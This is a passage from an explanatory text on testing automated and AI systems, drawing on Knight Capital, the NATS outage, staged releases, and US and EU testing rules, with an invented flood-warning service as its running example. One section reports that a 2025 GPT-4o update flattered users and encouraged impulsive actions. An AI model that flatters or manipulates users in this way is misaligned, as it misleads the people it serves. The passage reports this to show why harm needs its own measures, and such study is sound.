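Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the causes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when it had filled an order, without retesting the function. In 2012, they wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated it.

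A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth read the flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders when it should have stopped, turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

From about 8:01 am until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". These warnings pointed towards the cause, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. A drill that planted this error and waited for someone to respond would probably have shown that staff were missing the warnings.

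After the market opened, senior staff could see large holdings building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the trading limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute.

One attempted repair made things worse. The engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which left Power Peg on all eight. Orders with the reused flag then activated it on the other seven as well. Going back to the old code would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped sending orders with that flag.

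The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The company had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when staff left test data in a trading system after a weekend recovery drill and the system used it on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. The flood service's drills need a final step that removes all test data and confirms that it is gone.

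### UK air traffic control in August 2023

The second failure began at 8:32 am on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, when NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains that the plan was valid, but its route included two places with the code DVL: Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it.

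Because this was impossible, the software shut itself down to avoid giving controllers corrupt data. A backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The backup had a separate power supply and room but ran the same software, so it protected NATS against broken hardware but not against an input the software couldn't handle. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination of circumstances occurred.

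Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy hour. The failure led to no reported safety incidents, but it disrupted over 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. Expert help was slow to arrive:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both systems shut down |
| 9:06 | Staff contact a specialist engineer, who is on call at home |
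| 10:12 | They agree that the specialist should come in |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | Staff contact a design expert |
| 12:39 | The software's supplier joins a call |
| 12:58 | The supplier tells NATS how to isolate the flight plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |

The specialist could not do a full restart from home. After the specialist arrived on site, restarts failed because another system kept sending the same flight plan. The system's design made the specialist's login details hard to verify. NATS also lacked clear documentation of how its systems were connected, and no single person was in charge of the response.

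The supplier estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. Calling it earlier might have saved hours, though probably not the whole four-hour delay, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time the supplier joined. A holiday drill with a fault that only the supplier could explain would have shown how long the engineers took to call it.

NATS calculated that keeping specialists on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. Even if on-site specialists could have prevented the whole loss, they would have to prevent a similar failure every four to nine years to justify that cost. The review panel agreed that permanent cover might not be worthwhile, but saw a case for having specialists on site in busy periods.

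The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025) reports that airlines, airports and NATS held their first joint rehearsal in February 2025 and plan to repeat it annually. It also credits NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, with avoiding a repeat of the 2023 disruption. The Authority's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the regulator considered all 34 of the review's recommendations complete or part of continuing work. For engineering cover, the regulator relied on evidence from NATS that included a new command structure and revised job roles. A timed call-out on a public holiday would test this cover more directly.

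### Rehearsing the rollback

Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rolling back a model in normal conditions, because they will have to do it quickly in an emergency. The rehearsal should include everything that changed with the model. If the invented service's old model used an alert threshold of 5% and the new one uses 2%, an engineer who restores only the old model will leave the threshold at 2%, and the forecasters will get many more false alarms during the incident. Knight's engineers made a similar mistake when they restored old code without dealing with the flag.

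To check a rollback, testers can run data from a few past storms through the restored service and compare its forecasts and alerts with those the old version produced before the upgrade. They should also deliberately leave one server on the new version and see whether anyone notices. If the new version has stored data in a format the old one can't read, the rehearsal should expose that too.

Rolling back a new version cannot undo what residents have already done in response to its alerts, so limiting how many people the version can affect is as important as being able to remove it.

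### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, operators expand live use in steps and set conditions for continuing or stopping at each step. Engineers call the first step a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to deploy the change to only part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a way to use that judgement in deciding whether to continue.

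A release can look gradual without meeting these requirements. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the stock exchange programme the code was written for did not start until 1 August. The earlier days therefore gave no evidence of how the servers would handle the programme's orders, and all eight servers began handling them together on 1 August.

The first group should be small but similar to the rest. In the invented flood service, the region could choose three districts on the plain and one in a steep valley, and keep the old warning method running in all four. Choosing four districts on the plain would be safest, but the region would learn nothing about how the model performs in the steep valleys, where it is weakest.

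An exposure limit caps the harm a fault can do. It might restrict the number of people affected or decisions made, or the amount of money at risk. Knight had a limit of $2 million on the account where the unintended trades accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it, and the company's holdings grew to billions of dollars. Software should therefore enforce the limit, and testers should try to exceed it. On a closed test network, testers of the flood service could submit an alert for a fifth district and confirm that the software blocks it.

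Operators must also decide how long to watch each stage. A New Relic blog post reports a Google engineer's advice to balance the first stage's length, its size and the choice of metrics. A longer stage gives better data but delays the release, while a larger one represents users better but exposes more of them to a fault.

Calendar time can be a poor guide to how much a limited release has tested. The invented service would issue about 14 alerts a year, but only one or two would be in the four districts, so waiting for ten alerts there would take about seven years. Three months would be long enough to find software crashes and late data, but the region would have to rely on simulated storms and rehearsals for most of its evidence about floods.

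Operators should run the old and new versions at the same time where they can. If the new version starts in a wet month, comparing it with the old version's record from a dry month would make it look worse than it is.

Staged release also works better with good software tools. One Google team without such tools told Breck and colleagues that it had tried staged release once and found it so painful that it would never try again. Breck and colleagues value the method, partly because it can reveal that a new model won't load on older servers. But they would rather find such faults in earlier tests, when the faults are easier to fix.

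### Why a small first stage misses rare harm

Suppose a system causes serious harm in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and its first stage consists of 1,000 decisions. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The stage therefore has about a 90% chance of showing no serious failures. If the operators then released the system fully and it made a million decisions a year, it would cause about 100 serious failures a year.

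A stage of 10,000 decisions would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. Reducing that chance to 5% would again take 29,956 decisions.

The first stage is still useful because it can reveal common faults while few people are exposed to them. Later stages need their own observation periods because they provide most of the evidence about rarer faults. This assumes that someone notices each failure. A person wrongly refused a benefit may not appeal for months, so a two-week stage could end before the first complaint arrives.

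### Stop conditions

Planners should set the conditions for stopping a release before it begins, for the same reason they set pass criteria before a test. Some events should stop the release the first time they happen. For the hypothetical flood service, these could include an alert sent to the wrong district or a flood that the new version missed and the old method caught.

Commoner errors need a numerical limit. Suppose the service also answered residents' questions, and the old version got 1% of answers wrong. In a stage of 1,000 answers, an equally good new version would make about ten errors. The table shows how two possible limits would perform if errors were independent:

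| Stop the release at | Chance of stopping an equally good version | Chance of stopping a version with twice the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors | 0.3% | 53% |
| 15 errors | 8% | 90% |

The lower limit is probably better, because an unnecessary stop delays the region by a few days, while a bad version could mislead people during a flood.

The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that pre-release tests missed the problem, although some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI went ahead after good results from A/B tests, which compare two versions on different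 groups of users. Users may well prefer a model that flatters them, so if operators judge each stage by user approval, flattery could count in the model's favour. Operators need separate measures of harm, and a way for an uneasy tester to delay the next stage.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop a release without asking permission, but only the person who approved the system should be able to restart it. For the flood service, stopping means switching to the old warning method so residents still get alerts. The region can test this authority by showing a junior engineer a stop condition at three in the morning, when her manager isn't answering the phone, and timing how long she takes to act.

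### Which tests to repeat after a change

Once the system is live, almost any change can invalidate some earlier results. Repeating every test each time would be slow, and teams might put off useful repairs to avoid it. For the invented service, the planners might agree on these minimum requirements:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New data source | Schema and data checks, model accuracy, comparison of training and live data, loss of the new source |
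| Retrained forecasting model | All model tests, choice of threshold, replay, rollback |
| New alert threshold | Misses and false alarms, forecasters' workload in a simulated storm |
| New prompt for the language model | All public-output tests, including refusals, length and translation |
| New language model from the supplier | The same tests as for a new prompt, plus hostile prompts, speed, run-to-run variation and rollback |
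| New server or software library | Replay of the same inputs, heavy load, planted faults, rollback |
| Fewer staff or new shifts | Simulated storm, manual fallback drill, night call-out |
| More districts or a new use | Start again from the operating conditions and the list of hazards |

Changing even one number can affect several parts of the service. Lowering the hypothetical alert threshold from 10% to 2% doesn't change the model's probabilities, so nobody needs to recheck their calibration. But it raises the number of alerts over 20 years from 120 to 270, and forecasters have to check them all.

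Teams at Google told Breck and colleagues that adding a new data source takes much longer and brings more risk than combining existing data in a new way. One reason is that old records don't contain data from the new source. If the flood service added a rain radar, it would have no radar images of the 60 floods, so the engineers would have to estimate what the radar would have shown or wait years for new examples.

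A table like this can miss connections between parts. Knight's engineers in 2005 probably saw no reason to test a function the company no longer used. To catch unexpected effects, the flood service could run a short, fixed set of storms and drafts after every change, even one that seems harmless. It should also delete code it no longer needs.

### When a supplier changes its software

A supplier can remove a safeguard that its customer doesn't know about. In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of its flight-planning software had a check that would have handled the faulty calculation. The check would have set the flight plan aside for staff to process by hand while the system continued with the others. The supplier substantially rewrote the software in 2021 to support a change in airspace, and the new version didn't have the check.

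NATS did not know the check existed, so it had no reason to test for it. It argued that its testing duties did not extend to examining the supplier's code. The review panel found that reasonable, but said NATS should review how it makes sure that suppliers test their software enough. Customers can also run the old and new versions side by side on strange and faulty inputs and investigate every difference. This might have exposed the missing check, but only if the inputs had included a similar enough flight plan.

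Shelby points out that a provider can change a language model without notifying customers, and monitoring only for outages would miss any rise in wrong answers.

The flood service could check for such changes by having the model draft alerts from the same 50 invented forecasts every day and grading the facts in each draft rather than the exact wording, which can vary even when the model hasn't changed. If an update raised the rate of wrong shelter names from 0.2% to 5%, and errors were independent, the daily check would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 39%. Even an unchanged model would get a shelter name wrong on about one day in ten, so a single bad draft should lead to a larger test instead of an immediate shutdown.

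The region could reduce the problem by asking for a contract that guarantees a fixed model version, a month's notice of any change, and access to both versions during that month so that it can compare them. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, which makes a rollback impossible. Shelby recommends connecting to the model through software that lets the operator switch to another provider. The region could test the switch by drafting a day's alerts with a second provider's model in an isolated copy of the service, and grading them as strictly as those from the first.

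## Judging whether testing is a duty and how much is owed

The hypothetical flood service's test plan now includes rehearsed storms, night-time call-outs, a silent winter and a staged release. This work takes money and staff time, and residents keep the old warning method while they wait. Regional officials might agree that the work is prudent and still ask whether the region owes it to anyone.

### Why testing might be a duty

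The residents never agreed to rely on the model. Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, someone asleep in a ground-floor flat can't choose the software that controls whether she gets a warning. People who impose a risk on others without asking usually owe them some evidence that the risk is acceptable. That is a reason to test whichever method the region uses, since nobody asked the residents about the three-metre rule either.

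Automated errors can also spread before anyone can reverse them. A tired forecaster might misjudge one district, but a fault in the model can affect all 40 at once, and residents can't get back the time they needed to leave. Knight Capital's losses built up in only 45 minutes. The argument is weaker for slow, reversible decisions, such as which books a library recommends.

Residents also can't inspect the service, so they depend on people who can. The language model's supplier knows how it trained the model, while the region knows its rivers, shelters and forecasters, so each seems to owe the tests that only it can run.

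Finally, untested claims mislead the people who approve a system. A supplier who tells the fire chief that the service works in severe storms, without having tried it in one, misleads her even if the claim turns out to be true. Taken alone, this argument supports a weaker duty than the others do, because the supplier could fulfill it by admitting that nobody has run the test. The chief could then refuse approval or limit the release.

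Professional codes contain versions of these arguments. Under the Software Engineering Code, published on the IEEE Computer Society's website, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe" and it "passes appropriate tests", among other conditions. An engineer therefore breaks the rule by approving an untested system on trust, or one that passed a test suite the engineer knows is too easy.

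The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another professional society, asks in its code for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning. The code also gives members a special responsibility to provide "objective, credible evaluations", according to *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*. A supplier's engineer who ran a test five times and reported only the error-free run would not meet that responsibility. Neither passage explains how much testing is enough. A professional code is not a law, but a court may consult one when deciding whether somebody took reasonable care.

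### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case shows how existing law can apply to wrong automated advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within 90 days, and got no refund.

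Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

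The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and the airline had supplied no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Tests comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare rules might have caught the error, and a dated record of them might have helped the airline's defence, but these are inferences because the decision does not mention testing. The duty arose from a sale, so this small-claims ruling does not settle what a public flood service owes to residents who pay it nothing directly.

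The award is also too small to give companies much reason to test. An airline would have to lose about 490 such cases before the awards equaled a $400,000 testing bill, and most misled customers probably never bring a claim. Some governments therefore require testing in advance.

### What US federal agencies must do

The main US rule for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, so a federal agency running the invented flood service would probably have to start from the presumption that it is high-impact.

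Before putting a high-impact use into service, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and plan how to reduce the risks. It must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. Other requirements cover monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and feedback. The memorandum does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests.

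Agencies often buy AI without getting access to the code, model or data. They must then test it as a black box, for example by sending it queries and studying the outputs, or by giving the supplier test data and getting back the results. Sending queries usually gives better evidence, because a supplier that has the test data can adjust its system to fit them or repeat the test until the system passes.

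There are two main exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must let people opt out where possible, and must still follow the required practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

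Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses complied, or stop using them.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

The evidence comes mostly from the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already in service lacked some of the required information about risks. Agencies began publishing those inventories in January, before the deadline, and a missing entry does not prove that nobody ran a test, though outsiders could not tell whether anyone had.

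Reporters then asked 28 agencies what they had done by April. The table summarises some of the results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported that it had met every requirement; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in service; retired four others or moved them back to development |
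| NASA | Had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; another, in service, did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses in service as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

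Reclassifying a use removes the duty to test it. That can be reasonable. The Department of Energy's two uses, for example, were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. Other cases are harder to judge. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these moves by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A change in the rule may explain some of them, because the 2024 version also covered AI that "significantly" influenced an outcome.

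Agencies had also presumed another 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover more uses, including some that matter little, but the present test can leave out important ones. At the Department of Health and Human Services, only two of nearly 450 uses counted as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

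### Findings since April

The Department of Homeland Security's July update filled in most of the missing risk information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safety information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", which can exempt it from testing, although it had been operating since September 2025. The update also showed that an AI translation tool had been in use for about a year while the public inventory listed it as not yet deployed. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and ICE had failed to meet even minimal transparency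 standards.

In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that these uses include tools that help evaluate individual applicants. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that a tool that summarises candidates and makes recommendations will strongly influence who gets the job, yet would not be subject to the required safeguards.

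OPM's reasoning depends on how independent the review is. An agency that relies on human review to avoid testing should first test the review, for example by planting errors, as in the flood service's rehearsals. Human review also requires adequate staffing. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October a technology official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

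Some agencies had not worked out which of their AI uses were risky. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses in its inventory, but its inspector general found in September that it had no process for identifying them, according to Bracken's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inventory also left out a pilot that could flag people's pandemic loans as fraudulent. The inspector general considered it high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed. The same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report that the US tax agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

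### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as public bodies. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. Three of its articles deal most directly with testing.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service. They must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The flood service's plan to catch at least 18 of 20 floods would be such a threshold. Providers may also test in real-world conditions, under rules in another article. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't define acceptable risk with a figure, so a provider could choose a threshold that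 is too easy to meet.

Article 10 requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the system's intended use, and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination. If the Act applied to the invented service, the region would have to consider whether six floods in steep valleys were enough to represent those districts.

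Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, so the tests of corrupted readings and degraded modes would be relevant evidence.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the first group of systems, but a 2026 amendment postponed them. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explain that delays to technical standards and national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Cooley adds that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. The new dates are:

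| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Waiting for standards is reasonable, since without them two providers could test similar systems in incompatible ways, but the delay also gives providers a reason to release early. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 will face the duties only if their providers substantially modify them after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid these testing duties as long as it did not substantially modify the tool.

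### The cost of delay

The strongest argument against long testing is that people go without a better service in the meantime. OPM's director made a version of this argument when he said that failing to adopt AI may be reducing the efficiency and quality of federal hiring. In the hypothetical flood service, the model catches 54 of 60 floods at the 2% threshold, while the old rule catches about 45. The model therefore catches about nine more flooded district-days in 20 years, or 0.45 a year, so a six-month delay would cause about 0.2 more missed warnings on average.

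A hidden fault could do much more harm than the delay. Suppose it stopped the new service from issuing warnings during one storm that flooded five districts. The old rule would have caught about 3.75 of those floods, so the fault would cancel more than eight years of the model's advantage. This comparison justifies the delay only if testing has a reasonable chance of finding the fault. A region with no warnings at all should probably start a limited release sooner, with forecasters watching closely, because the model would catch 2.7 floods a year there that nobody catches now.

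Delay also matters to armed forces because an opponent may use the time. If an enemy already has a faster way to detect incoming drones, soldiers could die while testers finish their work. But a system that soldiers can't trust, like the Department of Defense's hypothetical chemical-weapon detector, may not make them faster. Richard and colleagues found that current tests support only limited claims, which suggests a compromise. A commander in a hurry could approve a narrow use that testers have examined and wait for evidence before widening it.

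Outsiders have few ways to check how armed forces strike this balance. M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems and refers agencies to separate policies, including the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. The government-wide inventory omits the department entirely.

### Faults that appear only in live use

Some failures appear only with real crowds, weather or customers, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. Tests also can't prove that a system will never fail, so it would be wrong to demand such proof.

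Testing before launch is still necessary, even though this objection shows that it is insufficient. A simple check for duplicate entries would have caught the file behind Cloudflare's outage. Some faults appear only in live use, so a system should reach few people at first. M-25-21's pilots and the EU's real-world tests both allow this. But a pilot needs a firm size limit and an end date. Otherwise, an agency can avoid testing a tool that is already in full use by calling it a pilot.

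### Testing that becomes paperwork

Required tests can become paperwork that nobody learns from. Anex-Ries warned that the federal rules should not become "a box-checking exercise". The inventories can't rule this out, because someone can complete a field without running a test hard enough to reveal a fault.

Hiring an outside assessor doesn't guarantee an independent assessment. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that when cloud services are vetted for US government use, the providers pay the assessors who check their security claims. This is a conflict of interest, and it would be one in AI testing too. M-25-21 requires a reviewer who did not develop the system, but that reviewer works for the agency that wants to use it.

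A better safeguard is to publish the pass criteria, the results and the version tested, and have the reviewer rerun a sample of the tests. If the region reported that its forecasters caught 19 of 20 planted errors, a reviewer could plant 20 new ones. Even poor records have some value. Customs and Border Protection deleted its safety information, and outsiders could tell only because the agency had published it earlier.

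### Organisations that cannot afford the tests

Many testing costs are the same for small and large users. A town of 5,000 people needs a flood simulator as good as a city's. The EU amendment responds to this problem by extending existing relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, with fewer than 750 staff. According to Orrick, the relief includes simpler documentation, lower caps on penalties, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try systems under official supervision. These measures reduce the cost of showing compliance more than the cost of testing.

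Sharing tests can reduce that cost. Suppose testing the invented service costs €0.4 million, of which €0.3 million pays for work that other regions could reuse, such as the simulator and the tests of the language model. If five regions split the cost of that part equally, each would pay €0.06 million plus €0.1 million for its own local tests, or €0.16 million in all. Each would still need local tests because it has its own gauges, shelters and forecasters. M-25-21 similarly tells federal agencies to reuse one another's code, models and performance assessments.

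A region that can't afford even the shared price can keep using the three-metre rule, which is safer than launching an untested model because floods are just as dangerous where budgets are small. But the region's residents would get worse warnings than their richer neighbours, and only outside money would fix that.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can help a region decide how much testing is worth paying for. Testing pays if

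(p₀ − p₁) × L > T + D

Here p₀ is the chance of a failed launch without testing, p₁ is the chance after testing and any repairs, L is the cost of a failed launch, T is the cost of testing, and D is the cost of the delay.

Suppose that for the invented service, testing costs €0.4 million, the delay costs €0.6 million, and a failed launch would cost €50 million. Testing is then worth its total cost of €1 million if it reduces the chance of failure by more than 1 ÷ 50, or 2 percentage points. That threshold would be 10 points if a failed launch cost €10 million, and 0.2 points if it cost €500 million.

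Nobody knows p₀ and p₁ exactly before testing, but the formula shows what people would have to believe to justify skipping the tests. Testing can't remove more risk than there is, so if the chance of failure were already below 2%, even perfect tests would cost more than they saved. An engineer who makes that argument needs evidence that the chance is below 2%, and most such evidence comes from tests.

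The total can also hide waste. Suppose the region tests in two rounds:

| Round | Cost, including delay | Chance of a failed launch | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0.2 million | Falls from 5% to 2.5% | €1.25 million |
| Second | €0.8 million | Falls from 2.5% to 1.5% | €0.5 million |

Together, the rounds cost €1 million and avoid an expected loss of €1.75 million, but the second round costs €0.3 million more than the expected loss it avoids. On these figures, the region should stop after the first round or find a cheaper second round.

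The answer also depends on whose losses count. If €45 million of the damage fell on residents, and the region counted only its own €5 million but bore the full cost of testing and delay, it would need a reduction of more than 20 points to justify testing. It might skip tests that its residents would gladly pay for. Legal duties to test are partly a remedy for this.

### What money leaves out

Officials can put a monetary value on a death, as planners of roads and flood defences often do, but the sum doesn't show who bears the risk. If most of the danger fell on a few steep valleys, a region-wide average could make it look small. Families there might reasonably object to bearing that danger so that everyone else could have the service six months sooner.

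Rights are even harder to price. Suppose an untested benefits system wrongly refused 100 people €200 each. The loss would be €20,000, far less than the cost of testing, yet each person was legally entitled to the money. Some harms also outlast the failure. A false alert may endanger residents for years if it leads them to ignore later ones.

The €0.6 million cost of delay has the same gaps. It doesn't show which family the old rule will fail to warn during the extra months, so a region can't assume that another test is always the cautious choice.

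The region could instead set a minimum that doesn't depend on the calculation, and use the calculation to decide on any further tests. Severity is a sensible basis for the minimum. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act likewise applies stricter controls to more severe risks. For the flood service, the minimum would include every test for a hazard that could leave people in a flooding house without a warning. Some of these tests take little effort, such as cutting the link to a gauge and watching the screen. A rehearsed night shift takes more, but the region would still owe it, because residents depend on those two forecasters and have no way to check them.
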